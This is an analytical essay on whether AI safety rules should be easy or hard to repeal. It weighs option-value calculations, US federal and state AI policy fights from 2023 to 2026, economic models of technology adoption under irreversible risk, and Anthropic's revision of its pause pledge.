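People may disagree about p, the chance that the rule is good. The more confident they are in the rule, the less they gain from being able to withdraw it. If b and c are equal and p is 80%, revocability helps only if reviewers are more than four times as likely to repeal a bad rule as a good one. For someone who thinks p is 50%, it helps if reviewers are at all more likely to repeal a bad rule than a good one.

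The size of b compared with c matters just as much. The reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have required some paperwork from a few very large companies, so its c was probably small, while a timely warning about a dangerous model could be worth a great deal. Suppose b is 30 and c is still 10, with the original 60% chance that the rule is good. The entrenched version is worth 140, and even the fairly selective review reduces this to 133.6, because occasionally repealing a good rule loses more than frequently repealing a bad one saves. Now suppose a licensing scheme might hold back useful medical research, and has an even chance of doing 10 of good or 20 of harm each year. The entrenched version is worth −50 and the revocable one about −2, so revocability removes nearly all of the expected loss, although the scheme is still not quite worth adopting. In general, the power to repeal is worth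 most for rules that could do a lot of harm and have doubtful benefits, and least for rules that would do little harm and might prevent something terrible.

The dispute over q and w is about politics, and the way governments have revised their rules provides some evidence on it. The 2023 order is a reason not to assume that repeal will be selective. Its lasting reporting rule never took effect, so the rule's results can't have influenced President Trump's decision to revoke the order. If elections rather than results determine when rules are repealed, q and w may be close, and w may even be higher.

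Finally, people may disagree about t, the time until the review. With the fairly selective review, waiting five years instead of two lowers the rule's value from 32.8 to 28, because a bad rule does harm for longer. But an early review is likely to be less accurate. If a review after one year repealed only 50% of bad rules and 30% of good ones for lack of evidence, the rule would be worth 21.8. This is a small version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which change is easy while people know little. The best date depends on how fast evidence arrives, so paying for good measurement could be worth more than scheduling an earlier review.

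### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a rule's effects stop at repeal. Listokin explains that they often don't, because repeal doesn't return the money companies spent complying or the time people spent learning the rule. If half of a bad rule's yearly harm continued after repeal, the revocable rule would be worth 21.6 instead of 32.8. If half of a good rule's yearly benefit also continued, the value would rise to 26.4.

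Review is also free in the example. In practice, officials have to collect evidence, companies and advocates pay people to argue over it, and legislators spend time they could have used on something else. A review that cost more than 12.8 would use up the whole gain.

Companies in the example behave the same way whether or not they expect repeal. In practice, a company that expects a rule to be repealed may put off hiring the staff or building the systems it needs to comply. If these delays lowered the benefit of a good rule from 10 to 8 a year, the revocable version would be worth about 22.7, only slightly more than the entrenched one.

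The most important assumption for AI is that the harm the rule prevents isn't catastrophic. The formula averages over good and bad luck, which is reasonable if a government that repeals a good rule by mistake can see the damage and restore the rule. Listokin distinguishes catastrophic harm from irreversible harm. A severe recession may be catastrophic, but if the economy recovers, the government can still use what it learned. He therefore treats such losses as a reason to expect less from a policy, not to stop experimenting. A disaster that killed most people would be both, and a single mistaken repeal just before it would outweigh any number of useful corrections. For rules against that kind of danger, the example supports revocability only if the chance of repealing a good rule is extremely small, which is one argument for making some of them hard to repeal.

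### Real options applied to AI rules

Gibson and Tang apply real options to AI most directly, in a working paper for the Harvard Kennedy School that the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, also published in October 2025. They think standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't fit AI proposals well, because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm is what they call "near-existential". They also consider break-even analysis, which calculates how large or how likely a benefit would have to be to justify a rule's cost. The 34% in the worked example is a break-even figure. It can be useful when nobody agrees on the true probability, since people need only decide whether they think the probability is above or below 34%.

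Gibson and Tang combine the options approach with the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before they have full proof of it. Given how much harm AI might do, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution while staying flexible. Caution and flexibility are harder to combine than they may seem, because the large b that justifies caution also makes mistaken repeal more harmful. With b at 30 in the example, reviewers have to be more than four and a half times as likely to repeal a bad rule as a good one for revocability to help at all.

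Other writers use the same theory to recommend fewer rules, at least for now. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies real options theory to the decision not to pass AI bills, arguing that premature regulation may get governance wrong. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate well later. In both positions, the option value comes from holding back. Listokin would agree if new rules were nearly impossible to withdraw.

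## The case for waiting or building capacity because rules stick

Several writers on AI policy expect many AI laws to become politically entrenched, which would leave those laws with little option value even if they are legally easy to repeal. These writers value flexibility as much as Listokin does, but they would protect it by passing few AI laws for now. They disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

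### Rinehart and the option to wait

Will Rinehart made the simplest case for waiting in February 2025. His article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) applies real options theory to AI bills. He thinks regulators hold a "regulatory real option" because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Waiting therefore doesn't rule out regulating later.

Rinehart adds that governments can already do much without new statutes. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and points to discrimination cases, consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Some critics say the risks are too great to wait. He replies that officials can use these tools now, that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

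Existing law works well for familiar harms, such as a bank's model that rejects applicants because of their race, but less well for new dangers, because most of its tools apply only after someone has suffered harm. His remark about detection is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. If a dangerous ability first appears in a company's own tests, officials will detect it only if the company tells them, and a general duty to tell them would probably require a new law.

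### Ball on path dependency

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries that early rules narrow later choices. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. His example was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. If a few AI companies became enormously rich, open models might spread power more widely, but an early rule that discouraged open models would have removed that remedy. Ball also said that open models might turn out to be terrible. Since nobody knows yet, he would take small steps and put off ambitious ones.

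Ball's position on two California bills shows how he applies this. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that he opposed SB 1047 in 2024 although he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks. He wasn't confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support even a light law, and he disliked the bill's fixed thresholds, which he thought were out of date before the governor vetoed it. Models at the time were poor at reflecting on their answers, catching mistakes and backtracking, and Ball publicly promised to change his position if they learned to do this.

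Then OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model. After a few weeks of trying it, Ball decided it was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Ball's kind of waiting is better defined than Rinehart's because Ball said in advance what evidence would change his mind. But his test depended on OpenAI's decision to sell o1 to the public. He couldn't have run the same test on a model a developer kept for its own use.

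A reader of the Hyperdimensional essay objected that inaction can also lock a society into a harmful path. Ball predicts that the politics of AI will become coarser and more populist, so a government that waits until it knows which policies are good may no longer be able to pass them. Ball would reduce this problem, though not remove it, by starting with "no regrets" measures, which would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives, and adding to them as evidence comes in.

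### Sticky statutes and environmental review

*How Not to Embarrass the Future*, a Lawfare article by Dickinson and Frazier (2025), describes how a bad law survives, which Rinehart and Ball say little about. Companies rearrange their business to comply with a statute, and the people who do the compliance work then have a reason to defend it. A large state's statute can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard before people understood the possible health effects of the flame-retardant chemicals.

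Dickinson and Frazier's main case study is environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before starting projects that would significantly affect the environment. They put the average cost of a statement at $250,000 to $2 million. The requirement has stayed in place despite this cost and despite a report they quote from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that "little information exists on the costs and benefits of completing NEPA analyses".

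This is good evidence that a paperwork duty can last without anyone showing that it works, but it doesn't show that the duty is a mistake. The auditors knew as little about the benefits as about the costs, so someone who thinks the reviews have stopped many bad projects can accept everything the auditors reported. The example is most useful as a warning to measure both, because neither side can make its case without that evidence. The warning applies directly to AI bills that require audits and disclosures. Dickinson and Frazier argue that if a government doesn't also pay for experts who can read the documents, it gets paperwork and the appearance of oversight.

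Dickinson and Frazier accept that legislatures could write temporary statutes with built-in reviews, but they doubt that politicians will, since voters reward visible action. They would rely mainly on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. A court can apply a standard such as reasonable care to a chatbot without waiting for a statute, and lawsuits uncover facts about what went wrong. They admit that courts are slow and sometimes inconsistent. A bigger problem is that courts mostly award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. For truly new risks of that kind, they would allow narrow, temporary laws.

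### What waiting is worth

Waiting preserves an option only if the government can still act when it has learned what it needs to know. The worked example from the previous section, with its ten-year rule that does 10 units of good or harm a year, can show how much depends on this. Suppose the government waits two years before deciding, and is as accurate as the "fairly selective" reviewers, turning down 70% of bad rules and 20% of good ones. If the rule has a 60% chance of being good, waiting is worth

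8 × (0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10) = 28.8

This assumes the government is certain to be able to pass the rule in year three. If it has only a 50% chance, the value halves.

| Chance that the rule is good | Entrenched rule now | Revocable rule now | Wait, sure to be able to act | Wait, 50% chance of being able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 40% | −20 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

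If a rule is probably bad and would be hard to repeal, the case for waiting is very strong. If it is probably good but would be hard to repeal, waiting is better only when the government has at least a 69% chance of being able to act later. A rule that is probably good and can be revoked is better than waiting in every case, because the public gets the benefit of the first two years. The disagreement with Listokin is therefore about whether real laws are as revocable as the "revocable" column assumes.

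These figures are biased toward waiting because they rest on the same assumption as Arrow and Fisher's theory, that a government learns as much by waiting as by trying the rule.

Nobody has measured the chance that a government will be able to act in time. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. State legislatures are quicker. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither figure is a forecast. Congress might move fast after a visible disaster, though a law written then might not be good.

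### Radical optionality

In their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock try to make sure that a government which holds back now could act well later. They rest the argument on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. It is profoundly uncertain what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, and how best to govern them.
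3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments can't start when the systems already exist.

Winter and Bullock differ from Rinehart mainly on the fourth assumption, because Rinehart thinks the existing tools are robust. Their argument relies heavily on the first assumption, but they say that justifying it is beyond the scope of their essay. They accept that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress levels off.

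They oppose strict rules now because they think governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and because regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress's attempt to deal with home taping. The law covered digital audio recorders, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They contrast it with the government's light regulation of the early internet, which they think has aged better.

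The 1992 Act is a convincing example of bad prediction, but it is weaker evidence that rules stick. A law that a new machine makes irrelevant may stay on the books for decades and do little harm. A law does more damage when it still constrains companies after the reasons for it have gone, and environmental review is a closer example of that. Winter and Bullock give no figures on how long laws last, so their claim that rules stick still needs to be tested against data.

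### The programme

Under Winter and Bullock's programme, companies would first publish what they can without giving away secrets and report more sensitive matters, such as safety test results, confidentially to a federal agency. Independent auditors would later check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover anyone who tells the proper agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken a law. Winter and Bullock show why that matters with the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.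 They write that a company that released a similar model without warning might have done serious damage and probably wouldn't have broken any law.

They would also give CAISI a statutory basis and more money, set voluntary security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, and hire more technical experts than today's rules require. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as CAISI receives. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in during emergencies.

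The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the expense many times over. Their argument may be right about total spending, but it is a poor guide to choosing between measures, since it would justify nearly any proposal that doesn't slow innovation.

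The programme also contains rules, which will be hard to change if regulatory regimes are sticky. Winter and Bullock answer that the burden is small, so a mistake would do little harm even if it lasted. This is plausible for a quarterly report from a handful of companies, but less certain for audits, which they admit are slightly more burdensome. The hiring plans help with the problem Dickinson and Frazier raise, since a report is more useful if someone in the agency can understand it.

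### Misuse, and the decision to act

Winter and Bullock concede that an agency with more capacity may use it too soon, unwisely, or on imagined problems. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, but they also worry that a government might use its new powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies, so they left broader emergency powers out of the programme. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. But the same powers might be needed in a real emergency.

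A programme limited to reports and expert staff is safer but less complete. It improves a government's judgment without giving it the legal power to stop a dangerous release. In the worked example, suppose the rule has a 60% chance of being good, and better information lets the government turn down 90% of bad rules and accept 90% of good ones. Waiting would then be worth 40 instead of 28.8. But if the government had a 50% chance of being able to pass the rule, waiting would be worth 20, which is no better than the entrenched rule.

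Someone must also decide when to regulate. In a shorter article on the same idea, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become so advanced that regulating it is a national security imperative. People who disagree about the danger today will probably read new evidence differently too. Governments could borrow Ball's method and say in advance what evidence would lead them to act, though they would still have to agree on the evidence.

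The objection that governance gains may not last applies to institutional capacity as well as to rules. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff there.

### The ten-year moratorium

Some opponents of AI laws have gone further than waiting and tried to stop states from regulating. In May 2025, a federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. The original text, quoted by Hung (2026), barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, after adding an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation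 heads to US Senate*.

The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the direct ban with a financial condition. Under its June text, states that chose to regulate AI would lose federal broadband subsidies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *AI Law Preemption Report*, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, to shorten the period to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. Blackburn said that Congress couldn't block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own (Hendrix, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, 2025).

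On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz himself urged senators to remove the provision after the compromise failed, and he may still have supported the idea.

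Someone who worries that rules are hard to undo could have supported the moratorium in good faith. State laws may last indefinitely and spread across the country, while the moratorium had an end date. It might have prevented one or two large states from setting policy for everyone, and Congress could still have passed a law at any time.

But a ban on regulating is itself a rule, and this one would have been hard to undo. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress passes so few laws that it would probably have neither reversed the moratorium nor replaced it with a federal system. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, the whole period in which they think transformative AI may arrive. A state that waits can act on what it learns, but under the moratorium, a state that learned in 2028 that it badly needed a rule could not have enforced one until 2035. The country would also have lost the information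 from disclosure laws like SB 53 and from seeing how different state rules work.

Winter and Bullock accept preemption in principle, but they want Congress to decide how to handle a subject first and then override only the state laws that get in the way, ideally in the same bill. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a prominent advocate of light regulation, as saying the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing". A second attempt in 2025, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

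### The December 2025 order

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws would lose some broadband money, and other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states unless they promised not to enforce such laws. The president also asked for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

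The order makes regulating more expensive for states but doesn't strike down any state law. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) estimates that about $21 billion of broadband funds is at stake. Because it is an executive order, it is far easier to reverse than the moratorium would have been, although a state that has dropped a bill under pressure may not revive it.

A Republican legislator in Utah proposed requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, assess risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. These requirements are close to the information-gathering that Winter and Bullock recommend. *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a memo in which the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith,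 2026) reports that the sponsor withdrew the bill but plans to bring it back. If the administration had wanted only to wait for better evidence, it would have had little reason to object to rules that produce it.

Colorado's AI Act would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the Act in court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (Brenner, 2026), this seems to have been the first federal attempt under the order to invalidate a state AI law. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but efforts to amend the Act were already under way, so it is hard to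 say how much the federal pressure mattered.

The White House also published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as a plan for Congress to override burdensome state laws. The White House opposes a new federal body to write AI rules and would leave that work to existing regulators and industry standards. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A bipartisan draft from June had proposed preempting state laws for three years, but its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

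## The case for making some safety rules hard to undo

Being hard to repeal could be an advantage in a rule that guards against a catastrophe, though Ball, Dickinson and Frazier count it as a drawback in a law. A government that wrongly repeals such a rule may never get the chance to correct its mistake, and a company can drop a safety promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Even a rule that is never repealed may do less good if companies expect its repeal and put off complying.

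### Harm that a restored rule can't repair

Suppose a rule removes a 1% yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe. One government repeals it, and the next restores it three years later. Restoring the rule reverses the legal change, but everyone faced about a 3% risk of catastrophe over those three years, and if the catastrophe happened, restoring the rule can't undo it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two principles for such risks in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under one of them, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. This principle applies Arrow and Fisher's option theory to regulation. For example, a rule that makes companies test a model before publishing its weights causes some delay but keeps open the choice not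 to publish.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case. He gives three grounds for it. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the size of the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Second, politicians may put off precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. Third, regulators may face uncertainty in Knight's sense, where they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

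The option argument supports having a rule but not making it hard to repeal, because a regulator who learns that the danger is small should repeal the rule. Sunstein's point about politicians better supports entrenchment. If officials undervalue distant benefits when deciding whether to adopt a precaution, they will probably do the same when deciding whether to keep it, and a barrier to repeal could offset that bias.

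### The permanent costs of over-regulation

Too much regulation also does harm that nobody can undo. If a rule delays an AI-designed drug by two years, and the drug would have saved 5,000 lives a year, then 10,000 people die who would have lived, and repealing the rule doesn't help them. Political bias can also favor too much regulation, because people harmed by a delay rarely know it and so get less public attention than the victims of a dangerous product.

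The fact that a harm is irreversible can't settle the matter by itself. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, concedes that the idea is poorly defined, since time only runs forward and any loss is irreversible in a sense. He says people might mean either that staying flexible has option value or that certain losses are different in kind from ordinary ones, or even unique.

If irreversibility means a loss of option value, rules that are too weak and rules that are too harsh can both cause it. A weak rule can let a company do something it can't take back, and a harsh rule can drive away the engineers and investors an industry would need to recover. The two mistakes differ more if irreversibility means a unique loss. Human extinction would end every later chance to correct anything, whereas a society that got its drugs two years late could still change its drug laws. But someone who expects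 AI to save a great many lives and thinks extinction very unlikely can accept all this and still conclude that delay is the bigger danger.

Economists who weigh AI's benefits directly against its risks get answers that depend on their assumptions. Charles Jones built a model in which AI raises economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether people should use AI in this model depends heavily on how much they dislike risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. The next three models address the more practical question of how fast to let a risky technology spread while people are still learning about it.

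### Slower adoption when damage may be permanent

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, all using an old technology. Each sector can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

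A planner who wants the best for society compares this year's gain with the danger of getting stuck. A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the size of the damage relative to N. The left side is the extra output the sector would get now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The product of these three is the yearly chance of being trapped. The bracket is everything society would then lose, with later years discounted at the rate ρ.

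In this model, people learn by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if it will, an expected wait of 20 years. By their formula for updating beliefs, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. As it falls, more sectors should switch to the technology, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

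In their numerical example, half the sectors that have switched to the new technology can't go back, and the damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6% a year, every sector should be using it only after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, that rises to almost 60 years.

A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because damage grows with the technology's abilities. It therefore threatens more permanent harm, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. This effect takes time to appear. Under the paper's formula, with the same numbers, the first sector should switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years rather than about 18 with the slower one, because the faster one sooner becomes much better than the old technology.

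The result also reverses when the damage is smaller than the value of what the new technology produces, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner, although still gradually. If nobody knows whether the damage would be small or large, even a modest chance of large damage justifies a longer delay. That uncertainty describes AI quite well, but the figures of 40 and 60 years depend on inputs that nobody has measured. For instance, the starting probability is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

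Unregulated companies would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a sector-specific tax on using the technology, and a simpler "regulatory sandbox" that bans it in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date. The ideal tax eventually fades to zero if λ is larger than g_N, as it is in both their cases. The model therefore supports strict early rules and protecting them from premature repeal, but it also supports relaxing them as the evidence improves. A ban that no later government could lift would eventually do harm in this model too.

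### Learning from use and learning from tests

Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that people learn just by waiting. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so nobody finds out if nobody adopts it.

He then compares a case in which society can drop AI after discovering harm with one in which it can't. The following numbers illustrate his model. AI brings 10 of benefit each period, but if it is harmful, it also does 30 of damage. Benefits and damage in the second period count 90% as much as those in the first. If people could learn nothing, AI would be worth adopting only when the chance of harm was below a third. Each entry in the table is the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period. In the last column, people learn from tests instead of from use. If AI is harmful, the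 tests have a 50% chance of revealing it, whether or not anyone adopts AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Can go back, learn from use | Can't go back, learn from use | Can't go back, learn from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If society can reverse its adoption of AI, trying it makes sense even when harm is fairly likely, for the same reason Listokin would try an uncertain policy. If it can't, a partial trial is often best. When tests can reveal the harm, waiting for them is better than adopting something permanent at a 30% risk. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

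Which column applies depends on the danger. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen before anyone outside the company uses it. It is much harder to test in advance how chatbots will affect teenagers or the job market. Gans focuses mainly on harms of this second kind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he says have precedents. Learning from use is a poor way to deal with catastrophic risks, because the first clear signal might be the catastrophe itself. His argument therefore weakens the case for entrenching rules about familiar harms but leaves the case for entrenching rules about extreme ones mostly intact.

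### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns both as the technology grows and as time passes, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more eager than the public to take risks, either because it captures more of the gains or because others bear more of the harm.

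The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. It can impose almost any scheme of taxes and limits, and it wants one that does as well as possible in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* is such a scheme. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up by the end of the period, and adjusts later caps as public evidence comes in. The company pays no tax below the cap and a prohibitive penalty above it.

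The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the company itself and had only public information. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than this. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap, presumably because it has seen something worrying or expects to learn more by waiting. Since the company is more willing to take risks than the public, a delay that seems worthwhile to the company is worthwhile for the public too. The cap therefore stops the company from going too fast without discouraging it from slowing down.

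The speed limit also doesn't require the regulator to bind itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe several ways a regulator can come to regret its scheme. A company might speed up or stop early to influence the next set of rules. Its behaviour might also reveal what kind of company it is, so that a scheme designed for many possible companies no longer suits this one. Or the regulator might lose the incentive to carry out its plan once the technology has grown.

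The speed limit avoids these problems because each cap is the one the regulator would choose if it were starting afresh. The cap depends on the evidence, the date and how far the technology has already spread, and the company can't get better treatment later by reaching the same point another way. The regulator also never has to threaten to undo what has already happened. Other schemes might do equally well in the worst case at the outset, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator would later want to change them. In a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only scheme that does this well in the worst case at the outset and that the regulator wouldn't later want to change.

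The danger of irreversible harm doesn't by itself require an irreversible rule. A regulator that could withdraw the cap at any moment would have no reason to withdraw it too soon. The cap can be loose as well as tight. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature.

However, the regulator in the model is the same one throughout, and it always wants what the public wants. The 2023 executive order ended because a new president with different aims took office, and nothing in the model protects a speed limit from that. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their proof weakens the argument for entrenchment that regulators can't trust their own later judgment, but it doesn't address the separate worry that someone else may be making the judgment later.

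### Promises that are best until the time comes to keep them

The best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if the decision-maker's aims never change. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, called *time inconsistency*, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which later helped win them a Nobel prize.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there. A government could try to achieve this by announcing that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that if enough of them build there anyway, the government will find it better to build levees than to let the houses flood. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Although the government was never foolish or dishonest, it would have done better to ban building there from the start.

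The same thing could happen with AI. A government might announce that it will order hospitals to remove any system that proves unsafe, but once thousands of hospitals depend on the system, removing it could kill more people than keeping it. A developer that expects this has little reason to take the announcement seriously. A speed limit is more like the ban on building, because it applies before anyone depends on the technology.

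A company's promise can have the same weakness. Suppose a company gains 8 by announcing that it will pause if it can't make its models safe, because customers trust it more and rivals may make the same promise. A pause would cost it 5, so on the day of the announcement, promising and then pausing if necessary is worth at least 3. But when the time to pause comes, the company already has the 8 and would only lose 5 by pausing, so it will break the promise. People who foresee this will give it nothing for the announcement. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 6, the company would pause and people could believe the promise, which would leave the company better off than it would be without the penalty.

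Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules that are difficult and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that changes to monetary and fiscal policy rules might take effect only after two years. Governments have mostly given control of interest rates to independent central banks instead. Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no obvious loss of growth or employment. Countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their central banks independent, so the correlation doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation.

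An independent central bank can change interest rates every month, but it is hard to change who sets them. Making it similarly hard to change who sets AI rules might work better than fixing the content of a rule for decades. In the United States, though, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the FTC makes an independent AI regulator harder to create.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out safety and security measures the company had to put in place before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause until the safeguards caught up. The company's board could change the policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

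Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests for dangerous abilities often produced ambiguous results, so it was hard to show that a model had crossed a line and harder to persuade anyone else. Governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to growth and competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable foreign governments, were probably beyond what one company could achieve alone. Its central argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least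 careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence the rest.

This fits the theory of time inconsistency in one respect. The pledge was easy to make when the dangerous models were still hypothetical, and Anthropic withdrew it when a pause had become a real possibility in a race worth many billions of dollars. Anthropic had also anticipated competition, since the first version of the policy allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival.

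But some of the company's reasons came from what it had learned. In 2023 it could reasonably hope that other companies would match the pledge and that governments would turn such policies into law. By 2026 it knew that this hadn't happened as much as it wanted. Revocability is meant to allow changes of plan for that sort of reason. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the decision came from learning and how much from temptation, and a company may not be able to tell either.

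The pledge had some effect while it lasted. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger security and stricter protections against misuse in biological and chemical weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them under the policy. So a promise that a company can drop may still lead it to take expensive precautions that it can afford. It is much less likely to make the company give up its market position, as a long pause might require.

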